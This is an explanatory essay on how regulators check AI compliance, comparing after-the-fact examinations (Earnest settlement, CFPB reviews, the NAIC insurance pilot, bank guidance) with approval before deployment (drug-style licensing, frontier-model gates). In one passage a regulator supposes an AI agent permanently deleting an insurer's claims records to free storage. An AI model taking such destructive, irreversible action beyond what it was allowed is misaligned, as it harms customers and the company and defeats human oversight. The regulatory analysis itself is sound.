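# Examining AI systems after the fact or overseeing them beforehand: how regulators can check compliance

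## What regulators check, and when they check it

To find out whether companies follow rules for artificial intelligence, regulators can check a system before a company trains or releases it, watch while the company builds and runs it, or examine afterwards what the system and its owner did. They face this choice both for ordinary commercial software, such as the models that banks, insurers and employers use to sort applicants, and for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The timing varies in older fields. Drug regulators approve a medicine before anyone sells it, while bank regulators monitor a bank for as long as it is open.

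### One credit model from design to use

Earnest Operations is an American lender that refinances student loans and makes new ones. Much about how it chose its borrowers is public because the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office investigated it. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the case, lists the state's allegations. Earnest denies them and admitted nothing by settling.

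Earnest's early refinancing model was a scorecard that used variables and weights staff expected to predict default. One variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average loan default rate at each college. Applicants could therefore lose points because of how other people from their college had repaid their loans. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A regulator with authority at the design stage could have read the list of inputs and removed this one before the model scored any applicants.

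Before Earnest used the model on customers, a regulator could have run it on sample applicants and compared the scores of different groups. According to the state, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. The company also designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, so any flaw in those decisions could carry over to the new model.

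In daily use the model was one part of a longer process. Automatic cut-offs removed some applicants early, including, until June 2023, anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder. Until 2018 underwriters could override the model, with no written policy on exceptions or practice of recording them. Staff chose the reason for a refusal from a drop-down menu, and versions of that menu left out educational variables that the model scored. Once the model is in use, a regulator can check who actually got a loan, at what price, and whether the refusal letter gave the true reason.

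Massachusetts checked at this last stage. Earnest paid $2.5 million under the settlement, which the attorney general announced on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). It had dropped the Cohort Default Rate from its refinancing model nearly eight years earlier, in September 2017.

### Rule timing and scrutiny timing

In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) call the stage before training *ex ante*, the stage after training but before deployment *ex interim*, and the stage after deployment *ex post*. But in policy debates, "ex ante oversight" often covers any check that a system must pass before training, release or use, which combines the first two stages. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, associates "ex post" with liability for harm. The term also fits a regulator's later inspection of records, conduct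 and outcomes, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

Gillis and colleagues think the middle stage sets algorithms apart from human judgement. A trained model is a mathematical object, and someone can run it on test cases before it makes real decisions. Earnest's underwriters used discretion that they didn't record, which left nothing comparable to test. The middle stage also lets a regulator separate what a lender did from what happened to it. The number of loans that go bad depends on who applies and on the economy as well as on the model, so a regulator who looks only at defaults may punish a lender for bad luck. It can be hard to say when this stage ends and deployment begins, though, because developers try systems out on a small scale and revise them.

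A rule can govern one stage and be checked at another. Gillis and colleagues call the stage a rule governs its "rule timing" and the stage at which someone assesses compliance its "scrutiny timing". For example, a ban on using the Cohort Default Rate governs a choice the lender makes before training, but an official could check compliance when the lender applies for a licence, when it presents the finished model, or years later from the files.

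The two kinds of timing can be combined in nine ways. Three of these are impossible in practice, because nobody can check compliance with a rule about a stage that has not yet begun.

| Stage the rule governs | Check before training | Check after training, before deployment | Check after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A lender shows its planned inputs to a licensing office | An assessor confirms before launch that the finished model leaves out a banned input | After a racial gap in approvals appears, an official looks for a banned input |
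| After training, before deployment | Impossible: there is no model yet | The lender files an account of how the trained model weighs its inputs, and the regulator reads it before launch | After a gap in approvals appears, an official asks whether the lender could justify the model it chose |
| After deployment | Impossible: there is no model and there are no results | Impossible: there are no results yet | An official compares actual approval rates across groups |

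Three of the six workable combinations are in the right-hand column, so regulators can set strict rules on inputs and design and still check compliance after the fact. Asking for such rules therefore doesn't settle when officials should check. The "before or after" debate combines the questions of what regulators check and when they check it, and people often answer only one of them.

The European Union's AI Act provides for checks both before and after deployment. It sets quality standards for the training data of high-risk systems and requires a conformity assessment before deployment, which in some cases an outside "notified body" must certify. Article 79 allows market surveillance authorities to evaluate a system already in use against the Act's obligations, including those about early design. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026),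 the authorities' enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, while the duties for standalone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027. Checks before release need definite criteria, and the delay gives a standards committee time to publish the technical standards that will set out how companies can comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites the late preparation of those standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

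Regulators can also check a model's results first and investigate further only if the results look bad. Gillis and colleagues read American disparate-impact law this way. A gap between groups opens the case, but the finding depends on whether the company had a business justification for the policy behind the gap, which is a question about how it developed the model. This approach saves officials from examining every model in detail, and Gillis and colleagues calculate the saving using a small numerical model of a lender. The drawback is that the lender has already turned people away by the time officials investigate.

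Regulators also need records to check early choices later. Apart from the money, most of what Massachusetts obtained from Earnest was a set of requirements to keep and share records. Earnest must keep a yearly inventory of each underwriting model, covering the algorithm and data used to train it, its parameters, its dates of use and its fair-lending test results. It must also keep records of individual decisions for four years, report to the state annually for three years after a first compliance report, and hand over raw data on request. An official in 2030 could use these records to check a modelling choice from 2027. Without them, the official may only be able to compare outcomes, the bottom right-hand cell of the grid, and even that requires data on who applied.

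### Who does the checking, and with what powers

Five kinds of checking recur in arguments about AI. People often use their names interchangeably, but they differ in who starts them and what can happen as a result.

| | Who starts it | What powers it carries | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | A regulator, with or without suspicion | A legal right to inspect the records and systems of firms under its authority | Findings, orders to fix problems, referral for enforcement |
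| Audit | The company, or a law that obliges it to hire an auditor | Whatever access the contract or the law grants | An opinion or a certificate |
| Investigation | A public enforcer that suspects a breach | Compulsory demands for documents and testimony | A settlement, a lawsuit, penalties |
| Continuous supervision | A regulator with a standing mandate | Ongoing access to information, and discretion in how to respond | Private pressure to change, then formal action |
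| Liability | An injured person or a public body that sues | Disclosure under a court's authority | Damages or a court order |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal regulator of consumer finance, describes its examinations of credit card and auto lenders in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). Its teams, which included data specialists, found disproportionately bad outcomes in approval and pricing for Black and Hispanic applicants at the card lenders. The teams then used open-source tools to build alternative models, keeping each lender's algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a version that appeared to reduce these disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. They directed the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves and to document the business need behind each model. The CFPB did this without a court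 and withheld the lenders' names, though its supervisors can refer a case to its enforcement office.

A federal rule has since removed the legal basis for those findings about unequal outcomes. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page records that a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from the federal regulation on equal credit and stated that the underlying statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the change. The NCLC reports a pending suit in Washington to overturn the rule, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announces another, which two civil-society organisations filed in Massachusetts in October. Unless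 a court restores the test, a federal examiner who ran the same statistics today could find the same gap but no breach on that evidence alone, whether the check came before or after the system was in use.

The Earnest case was an investigation by the attorney general under the state's consumer protection statute. The office based its allegations partly on internal messages in which staff discussed individual underwriters' biases. An examiner who saw only the model and its results would have missed those messages. The outcome was also public and named the lender, and a court could enforce the lender's promises.

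Continuous supervision is harder to describe because so much of it happens in private. Hsu (2024), in *Evolving Bank Supervision*, compares regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. Hsu was then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks in the United States. The agency assigns a team of supervisors to each bank. They examine the bank, monitor it and talk with it regularly, and they try to correct its habits before anything goes wrong. An examination can thus be one part of supervision. Supervision also means that officials already know the bank when they arrive to examine it, and that they can press it to change its practices and escalate if it resists.

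An independent auditor belongs to neither the company nor the state and has only the authority that others give it. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body can stop a system from going forward by refusing to certify it. The Massachusetts settlement lets Earnest hire an outside reviewer to help assess its compliance, but Earnest stays fully responsible for the result.

Liability doesn't require officials to visit a company, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Where liability is strict, taking reasonable precautions is no defence, and Gillis and colleagues note that the firm in effect becomes an insurer against the harm.

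### What a trained model is, and who can see into it

A trained model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. During training, the program makes predictions about past cases, measures how wrong they are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The code states only how to combine the inputs with the weights, so reading it reveals little about which applicants the model will score highly. Reading the weights doesn't reveal much more, because each decision in a large model depends on a huge number of them acting together. An examiner with black-box access can only query the model, for example by submitting an application, changing the applicant's college, and seeing whether the score moves. White-box access also lets the examiner inspect and modify the weights and the activations, which are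 the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. This makes possible techniques for studying the model's internals, but it does not by itself include access to the training data or the company's files.

Earnest's scorecard was relatively easy to check because people had chosen its weights and could list them. The CFPB's examinations of auto lenders involved harder cases, including some models with more than a thousand input variables. Examiners worried that lenders could not effectively monitor whether a variable or combination of variables was standing in for race or another protected trait. Earnest had a similar problem with the second model it used to generate reasons for refusals. When that model produced no specific reason, an employee had to supply one without any insight into the decision.

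A company knows more about its model than a regulator does, because it picked the data, tried other designs and saw their results, and knows what it was trying to achieve. It also has its own aims, including profit, which give it a motive to disclose selectively. Gillis and colleagues add that privacy or intellectual property may prevent even a willing company from sharing everything, and that a regulator may be unable to understand a complex model in full. Officials then work from simplified descriptions, such as a ranking of the most important variables, a simpler stand-in model, or results on a limited set of test cases. These are enough only if they keep the information the regulator needs. For example, a summary that separates careful models from sloppy ones, but not cautious lending from risky lending, is useless to a regulator worried about risky lending.

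A company may not have all the information a regulator needs. If the allegations are right, Earnest did not know whether its models had a disparate impact, because it had not checked. Its own policy required written certification that each new underwriting criterion met its fair-lending rules, but its compliance officer never received one. The CFPB's teams also found alternative models that the card lenders had not adequately searched for. A right of access can give regulators the information a company keeps to itself, but some information does not exist until someone with the skill and the data does the work to produce it.

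Some people who start from these facts think regulators should examine conduct after the fact. Others think regulators should approve systems before deployment, that companies should write safety plans for the state to verify, or that officials should supervise continuously from inside the company. These four groups disagree about how much the timing of a check matters, whether examiners know what to look for, what they can learn from a model's internals, and how a public body can get the access and skill it needs.

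## The case for examining conduct after the fact

People who want regulators to examine AI after the fact think officials learn most about a system from what its owner has done with it. By then the system has scored applicants or priced policies, so an examiner can compare the company's account of it with what happened to customers. Officials can concentrate on the firms with the worst results, and companies can release new products without waiting for approval. The obvious objection is that somebody has to be harmed first. American regulators of insurance, consumer finance and banking already examine AI in this way, and their recent work can be used to test the argument at each step of an examination.

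### Choosing the firm and requesting information

In the United States, states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). A state regulator can open a market conduct examination, which inspects how an insurer treats its customers, or a financial examination, which checks whether the insurer can pay what it owes. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI for state regulators to issue to insurers. It guides insurers in applying existing law on market conduct, corporate governance and unfair trade practices when they use AI. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. Regulators expect each insurer to have an "AIS Program", meaning the controls and processes it adopts to use AI responsibly.

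Examiners still had no common set of questions for checking whether insurers met those expectations, so an NAIC working group drafted one. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the group renamed it from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, and that it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Some added the questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them out as a stand-alone questionnaire. States can change the questions and don't have to use them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The working group planned to consider a final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting, which *NAIC Advances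 Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) dates to 14–17 November in Dallas.

Under the NAIC's draft of the supplement (2026), examiners choose which firms to examine by following the handbooks they already use. They might pick an insurer because its turn has come, because customers have complained, or because its prices or accounts look odd. Supporters of after-the-fact examination argue that this lets examiners go where there are signs of trouble, whereas an approval office has to read every application, including the many for systems that would never have hurt anyone. States in the pilot planned to apply the same principle within each firm, spending more time on systems that could seriously harm consumers or the insurer's finances and less on back-office software, according to the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026).

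Complaints are a weak guide to AI, though. Someone who gets a high quote for car insurance rarely knows that a model produced it, and has no way to compare it with other people's quotes. So regulators need to find out which AI systems a firm uses even when nobody has complained. The supplement contains four sets of questions for this purpose, called exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies | What an examiner can learn |
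|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of its AI systems and models in each part of the business, and an inventory with uses and risk levels | Where AI affects customers or the insurer's finances, and how much of it is new |
| B | Its AIS Program, as a narrative or as a checklist with page references | Who is responsible for AI, who tests it, and how the insurer handles complaints and vendors |
| C | For each high-risk model, its version, launch date, developer, limitations, testing and any regulatory action over it | Whether the insurer tested the model, when, and for what |
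| D | The sources and uses of about two dozen kinds of data, from driving behaviour to social media | Whether a model uses data that could stand in for race or another protected trait |

Examiners can start with Exhibit A and may stop there if, for example, they are examining claims and the insurer doesn't use AI for claims, since the other exhibits would add little. Exhibit A has separate columns for generalised linear models, a standard statistical technique, for generative and agentic models, and for everything else. Agentic models carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person's input at each one. The inventory gives each model's "inherent" risk, or its risk before any safeguards, so an insurer can't make a hazardous model look safer by citing its controls.

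Exhibit D has a line for education level. Earnest was a lender, not an insurer, but a similar line on a lender's form would have led an examiner towards Earnest's use of college default rates.

### Paperwork and proof

The insurer supplies everything in the four exhibits, so a company with good paperwork and bad practices could do well on them. The insurer also decides which of its models count as high-risk for Exhibit C. Regulators can ask how it made that decision and compare the answer with the inventory. If an insurer labelled a claims-denial model "low risk", an alert examiner could notice the discrepancy, but the forms include no automatic check for it.

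Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, discussed this problem with the working group in August 2026. According to the NAIC minutes, he said that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. He suggested that a company should be able to point to events, such as an employee challenging a system's result and changing it, or the company acting on a problem its monitoring found. He considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never led to any change. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, asked whether written procedures were starting to appear. Imsirovic replied that he had heard about most practices in conversation and hadn't seen much documentation. When he asked about governance, the most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop.

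Regulators have good reason to examine systems in use, because some evidence about compliance can't exist before launch, except perhaps from a trial. A company seeking approval can describe how employees will review a model's decisions, but only a company that has run the model can produce cases in which a reviewer disagreed with it, or report that there were none in two years of use.

Insurers' trade groups had the opposite complaint, that the paperwork requires too much. In comments collected in the NAIC pilot documents, the American Council of Life Insurers wanted to drop Exhibit D entirely. A member company of another trade group said it might be unable to give the required detail for systems it licenses from vendors. Other commenters pointed out that companies often can't trace the training data of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run. The requirements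 are a burden, especially for a small insurer that uses AI only through purchased software. But if an insurer can't find out what data went into a model that affects its customers, a regulator can't rely on the form and has more reason to look at the decisions the model leads to.

### From files to tests

To see how a car insurer's claims model works in practice, an examiner could draw a sample of claims that the insurer paid, reduced or refused. For each one, she would look at the data the model received, the score it produced, what the claims adjuster did with the score, and the letter the customer got. She might find failures outside the model, such as an adjuster who accepts every recommendation within seconds or a letter that gives a reason unrelated to the score. Some commenters on the NAIC's draft asked for this kind of end-to-end testing because checking the model alone doesn't show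 whether the whole automated process works.

The examiner can then interview the people who appear in the files. Imsirovic told the working group that human review has to be meaningful, which depends on the reviewer having enough information, time and authority to question a result. Adjusters know how many claims they handle in an hour and what happens to colleagues who often overrule the model, facts that a policy manual is unlikely to record.

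The CFPB's examinations of card lenders, described in January 2025, went on to statistical testing. The examiners linked part of the racial gap in outcomes to particular scoring models, some of which contributed to disparities in several card products, and then built alternative models. The CFPB wrote that the way lenders had "developed or implemented" their models seemed to explain some of the disparities. Regulators can't fully check implementation in advance. An approval office can test a model on sample applicants, but it can't observe the cut-offs and prices that a lender later attaches to the scores, or know exactly who will apply.

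The search for alternative models gives less support to the case for waiting. Building one requires the lender's data and some open-source software, and most of this can be ready before launch. The examiners told the lenders to make such searches part of how they test and approve models. In effect, the examiners found after the fact that the lenders' own checks before launch were inadequate.

Examiners also found that auto lenders had no process to ensure that someone adequately reviewed an input for fair-lending risk before a model used it. The lenders kept any input that purportedly improved accuracy, without having to establish by how much. They lacked clear business justifications for the inputs they had identified as most predictive of a protected trait. An outsider who could only query the finished model would have learned little of this, because it concerns what the staff knew and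 what they did about it.

The examiners also checked refusal letters. Lenders must tell applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored. When a model has more than a thousand variables, lenders need a separate method to identify the main reasons, and the auto lenders had not validated that their methods were accurate. An applicant wrongly told that she was refused because of low income may spend a year trying to raise it when her score depended on something else.

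### Findings, orders and follow-up

An examination ends with findings and, if something is wrong, instructions to fix it. The CFPB told the card lenders to test their models for disparities and to set a benchmark for judging whether each model met the business need they claimed. They also had to record how each alternative model performed and why they chose the one they used. Auto lenders had to review how each input related to creditworthiness and whether it might stand in for a protected trait before using it. They also had to test the methods they used to choose reasons for refusal letters.

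Follow-up shows whether a firm has done what examiners told it to do. When the CFPB published its account, the card lenders had begun setting up processes for finding less discriminatory models. The auto lenders had submitted revised policies and reports on their efforts to validate the reasons in their letters, which examiners were still reviewing. These are early signs of compliance, but examiners would have to run the same statistics again on later decisions to find out whether the gaps in approvals or prices had narrowed.

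Such a follow-up has had less legal force since the 2026 federal rule removed the "effects test". The findings on refusal letters have a firmer basis, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give specific reasons. A lender that deliberately used an input as a substitute for race would also still have a legal problem, because that concerns how it treated applicants and not only unequal results.

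### Harm before correction

None of the orders the CFPB described included payments to people the lenders had already refused or overcharged. The orders improved how lenders would treat later applicants, but a better process in 2025 is little use to someone who needed a car in 2023.

Supporters of after-the-fact examination argue that examiners can order compensation, which can make up for much of the harm that financial products do. A lender can refund excess interest, and an insurer can reopen a claim. Files from actual use also help identify whom to pay, which a test before launch can't do. Other firms can also learn from one firm's errors. The CFPB's account gave no names, but it had enough detail for a competitor to check its own refusal letters.

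Delay also harms people, although they are harder to identify. If a new credit model can recognise reliable borrowers whom an older scorecard turns away, each month the model waits for approval leaves those borrowers without loans. The regulator never hears from them, because they don't know that a better model exists. This argument depends on the new model being better, which a company will always claim. The argument is more convincing for a modest change to a familiar product than for a system unlike anything in use.

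How well these answers work depends on whether the company can undo the harm. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada insurance regulator, raised this point at the August meeting, according to the NAIC minutes. If a chatbot gives a customer false information, an employee can correct it. But if an AI agent permanently deletes the insurer's claims records to free up storage, the company may never recover. Stolyarov compared this with the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which disabled the systems of airlines and other businesses. An examiner who arrived after the deletion could find out who had given the agent permission to delete files, but couldn't restore the records.

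The case for examining conduct after the fact is strongest when harms are small, frequent and reversible, because examiners have a large record to study and companies can compensate the people affected. Lending and insurance produce many harms of this kind, which helps explain why regulators in those fields rely heavily on examinations. But some harms in these fields, such as a refused mortgage or a denied medical claim, are harder to put right, and compensation that arrives years later may be too late to help.

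### Systems that change between examinations

Examinations are also slow enough that a company can retrain a model several times before one is finished. Massachusetts settled with Earnest nearly eight years after the company dropped the disputed variable from its refinancing model. Even the NAIC's pilot, which consists largely of questionnaires, was scheduled to take about seven months, and the working group warned that some states might not finish by the end of September.

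An organization's AI system can also change without the organization doing anything. Imsirovic pointed out that a vendor's update can alter how an insurer's system behaves, and that the risk can build up if the insurer doesn't review the change. A system can become more capable even when its model stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had frontier models carry out simulated cyberattacks. When it raised their computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, their performance improved by 59% with no retraining. More time, better tools or wider permissions can have a similar effect.

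Imsirovic concluded from this that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. That weakens the case for a one-time check before release at least as much as it weakens the case for examinations. A certificate issued in January covers the system as it was then, while an official who inspects it in October at least sees the current version, tools and permissions. Exhibit C helps by requiring the insurer to give each model's version number, launch date and latest test date. Imsirovic also wanted companies to decide in advance which changes would trigger new testing.

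An examiner may have to investigate a customer's complaint about a decision an insurer made two years ago. If the insurer has since replaced the model without keeping the old version, the examiner can learn almost nothing about that decision by running the new one.

Agentic systems make the gap between visits more serious. The UK institute, working with the Bank of England, reviewed more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system, rather than only read from it, rose from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that could execute payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. Imsirovic told the working group that insurers' own agentic systems are mostly still in early pilots, so examiners have some time to adapt. But an examination every few years could miss a company's entire shift from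 having no such agents to relying on them. If a system can pay claims by itself, the insurer has to monitor it between visits and be able to stop or reverse its actions.

### General rules and bank examinations

Officials who examine conduct after the fact can work with broad rules. A law against unfair claims practices applies whether an adjuster, a spreadsheet or an AI agent denied the claim. The CFPB has likewise written that consumer finance law has no exception for advanced technology. Officials usually need more detailed criteria to approve a system beforehand, as the delay to parts of the European Union's AI Act shows.

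The NAIC's working group showed this flexibility on a small scale. Between versions 4.0 and 5.0 of its supplement, it added a definition of agentic AI and reorganised Exhibit A so that insurers would count generative and agentic models separately. It made these changes during the pilot and without a new statute, because the supplement only helps examiners gather evidence about compliance with existing law.

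Bank regulators have taken a similar route. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine*, reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination. This Quartz article relies on a Reuters story with three unnamed sources. Examiners ask what technical limits banks have placed on their models, how people review the output, who can step in when a system fails, and whether the bank has a "kill switch". They also ask whether AI tools draw on data without the bank's authorisation, and how the bank would separate itself from a vendor whose system had been compromised. So far the agencies have used these conversations mainly to gather facts and have not required particular practices. They have no rulebook specific to AI, so examiners use existing tools for model risk, outside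 vendors and consumer protection.

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new version, summarised in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers how banks develop, test, use, validate and monitor models, who is responsible for them, and how to handle models bought from vendors. Validation includes checking whether a model's design makes sense and analysing its outcomes. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many or complex models.

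The guidance has large omissions. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI, saying that these are new and changing quickly. They also excluded simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. An automatic cut-off like Earnest's rule on immigration status would probably fall outside the guidance, even though it determined who got a loan. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that it will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance.

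The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Examiners who review credit models now have less written direction from the agency, though the older documents may well have needed replacing. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, before deciding what else to do.

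A bank examiner can ask whether an AI agent has a kill switch, but if the bank answers that it doesn't, the April guidance gives the examiner no standard to cite. The examiner would have to argue that the missing switch breaches a broader duty, such as the bank's obligation to manage its vendors or protect consumers. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to sort out many of the concerns about agentic AI for themselves. Tolomia reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future". JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention.

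General rules let examiners start asking about a new technology at once. But an official eventually has to tell a company that a particular practice isn't good enough, which is difficult if nobody has written down what good enough means. Fact-finding visits can supply the experience needed to write such standards but can't substitute for them in the meantime.

### Whether the prospect of an examination deters

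Regulators won't examine most firms in any given year, so the case for after-the-fact checking depends largely on deterrence. A company that expects an examiner to ask for an inventory of its models has a reason to make one beforehand. In *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Request*, the law firm Foley advises insurers to treat a request to join the pilot as an early, examination-style inquiry that may influence which risks regulators target later. This advice suggests that insurers' lawyers take the regulators' questions seriously, but it isn't evidence that customers get better treatment.

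Examinations will deter a firm that cares only about money if complying costs less than the firm would expect to lose by violating the rules. That expected loss is *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that a regulator examines the firm while a violation lasts, *d* is the detection probability, or the chance that the examination detects the violation, and *L* is the amount the firm loses if it does.

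Suppose that proper fair-lending tests would cost a lender $300,000, that it has a one-in-four chance of being examined, and that examiners would recognise the problem half the time. The chance of getting caught is then one in eight, so the penalty has to exceed $2.4 million, about what Earnest paid, before skipping the tests costs more on average than running them. If examiners would recognise the problem only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $12 million. Apart from Earnest's payment, these figures are invented, and real managers also care about their reputations and about obeying the law. But the calculation shows why rare or unskilled examinations need large penalties to deter violations.

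The American programmes mostly lack such penalties. The CFPB did not name the lenders it examined, and the remedies it described mainly required them to do work they should have done already. A lender that waited for an examiner would have postponed that expense and might have avoided it. The bank agencies have said they will not criticise banks for ignoring their model risk guidance. State regulators keep insurers' answers to the NAIC's questions confidential, and the life insurers' trade group asked in February 2026 whether findings from the pilot could lead to penalties, according to NAIC working group minutes (2026).

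Regulators have a reason to be gentle at this stage, because officials who are still learning about AI need companies to describe their systems candidly, and companies are more likely to do so if their answers won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But this gives firms outside the pilot less to fear. A regulator could use the first round of examinations to learn and announce a date after which violations will bring public penalties.

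Larger penalties would not solve the problem for every kind of harm, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Raising a fine beyond that amount gives the company no further incentive to be careful. An insurer whose agent has erased its claims records may have little left to pay with. A start-up with few assets may reasonably expect to be bankrupt before any examiner arrives, so the threat of an examination gives it little reason to be careful.

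## The case for approval before deployment

Under an approval scheme, a company can't release an AI system until a regulator agrees that it is safe enough. This constrains even a start-up that expects to be bankrupt before any examiner arrives, because it has to satisfy the regulator before its system can harm customers. Some advocates want approval only for frontier models that could cause a disaster, while others want it for everyday systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

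### What approval requires

Advocates of approval before deployment often take drug regulation as their model. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts how Congress then required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object. In 1962 Congress extended this to 180 days and also required evidence that the drug worked.

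The 1962 law also made companies wait for the agency's approval before selling. Previously, they could start if the agency had not acted within the 60 days. In a full approval scheme, the applicant has to prove its case, the regulator decides what evidence would prove it, and nobody may sell the product in the meantime. Under this rule, an overworked agency delays good products instead of letting bad ones through, as it would have under the 1938 rule.

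Approval normally covers one product, while a licence can cover a company or an activity, such as training very large models. Proposals for AI often mix the two.

### Why make companies wait

Andrew Tutt made an early version of the argument in a law review article, *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Tutt thought criminal law and lawsuits would handle complex algorithms poorly, because it is hard to measure the harm an algorithm does, trace its cause and decide who is responsible. He proposed a new federal agency that would sort algorithms by their design and potential for harm, and keep the most dangerous kinds off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. The agency could also require disclosure or restrict how companies used an algorithm.

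Harm spread thinly over many people, as with insurance quotes, is especially hard to trace because no single customer can see the pattern. Salvador makes the related point that developers of frontier models collect much of the reward if things go well, while the public bears most of the damage if they don't.

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale apply the argument to ordinary high-risk uses in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They think regulators have relied too heavily on reacting to harm, which leaves people injured by foreseeable faults with little recourse. They would require a company to show, before using a system, that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and open to correction. Under this rule, Earnest would have had to show beforehand that its models didn't discriminate. If it had never tested for disparate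 impact, as Massachusetts alleged, regulators could have refused permission for that reason alone.

Requiring approval can produce new evidence, because a regulator will usually want more proof of safety than a company would have gathered for itself, which gives the company a reason to run more tests. The company also has a reason to be honest, because it will need approval for another model in a year or two, and a regulator that has caught it cheating may demand more proof next time. Salvador thinks this pressure is stronger in AI than in aviation, where a manufacturer can keep selling an old design for a long time.

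*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes three problems that strengthen the case for approving frontier models before deployment. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Safeguards on a released model may fail, because users keep finding ways around them. Models also spread, and many more people could misuse one than could build one. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running a finished one cost far less.

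Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023. Researchers could apply to Meta for its weights, and within a week people had posted them on several public websites. A regulator that later found a dangerous ability in such a model could order the developer to withdraw it, but couldn't retrieve the copies.

Thieves can also steal a model before its release, which is the main reason Anderljung and colleagues consider licences for developing frontier models as well as for deploying them. A development licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They cite two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

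The risk of theft is a good reason to check a company's security before training starts, since a later inspection can't undo a theft. It isn't by itself a reason for officials to judge what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues also limit licensing to activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules can't handle. They thought licensing the AI systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified.

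### The gates in *Certified Safe*

Salvador turns the idea into a procedure modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee each large model through five phases.

| Phase | What the company provides | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The amount of computation it plans to use | Whether the model needs approval at all |
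| Before training | The design and training data, a timetable, predictions of the model's abilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results from partly trained versions, and a plan for the final tests | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model must satisfy |
| Showing compliance | Results and arguments for each requirement | Whether the company may deploy the model, where, and with what safeguards |
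| After deployment | Incident reports, repeated tests and notice of changes | Whether to suspend or revoke approval |

Only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would normally enter the process. When Salvador wrote in August 2024, no known model had been trained with that many. A board of officials and independent experts would make the main decisions.

Before training, the company would have to predict, within a stated margin, how well the model will perform at several points during training. If it overestimates the model's performance, it has to pay for security it doesn't need, and if it underestimates, the board may step up its scrutiny or stop the training. For example, the board might order a pause if a model a third of the way through training already matched the best existing model and was still improving quickly.

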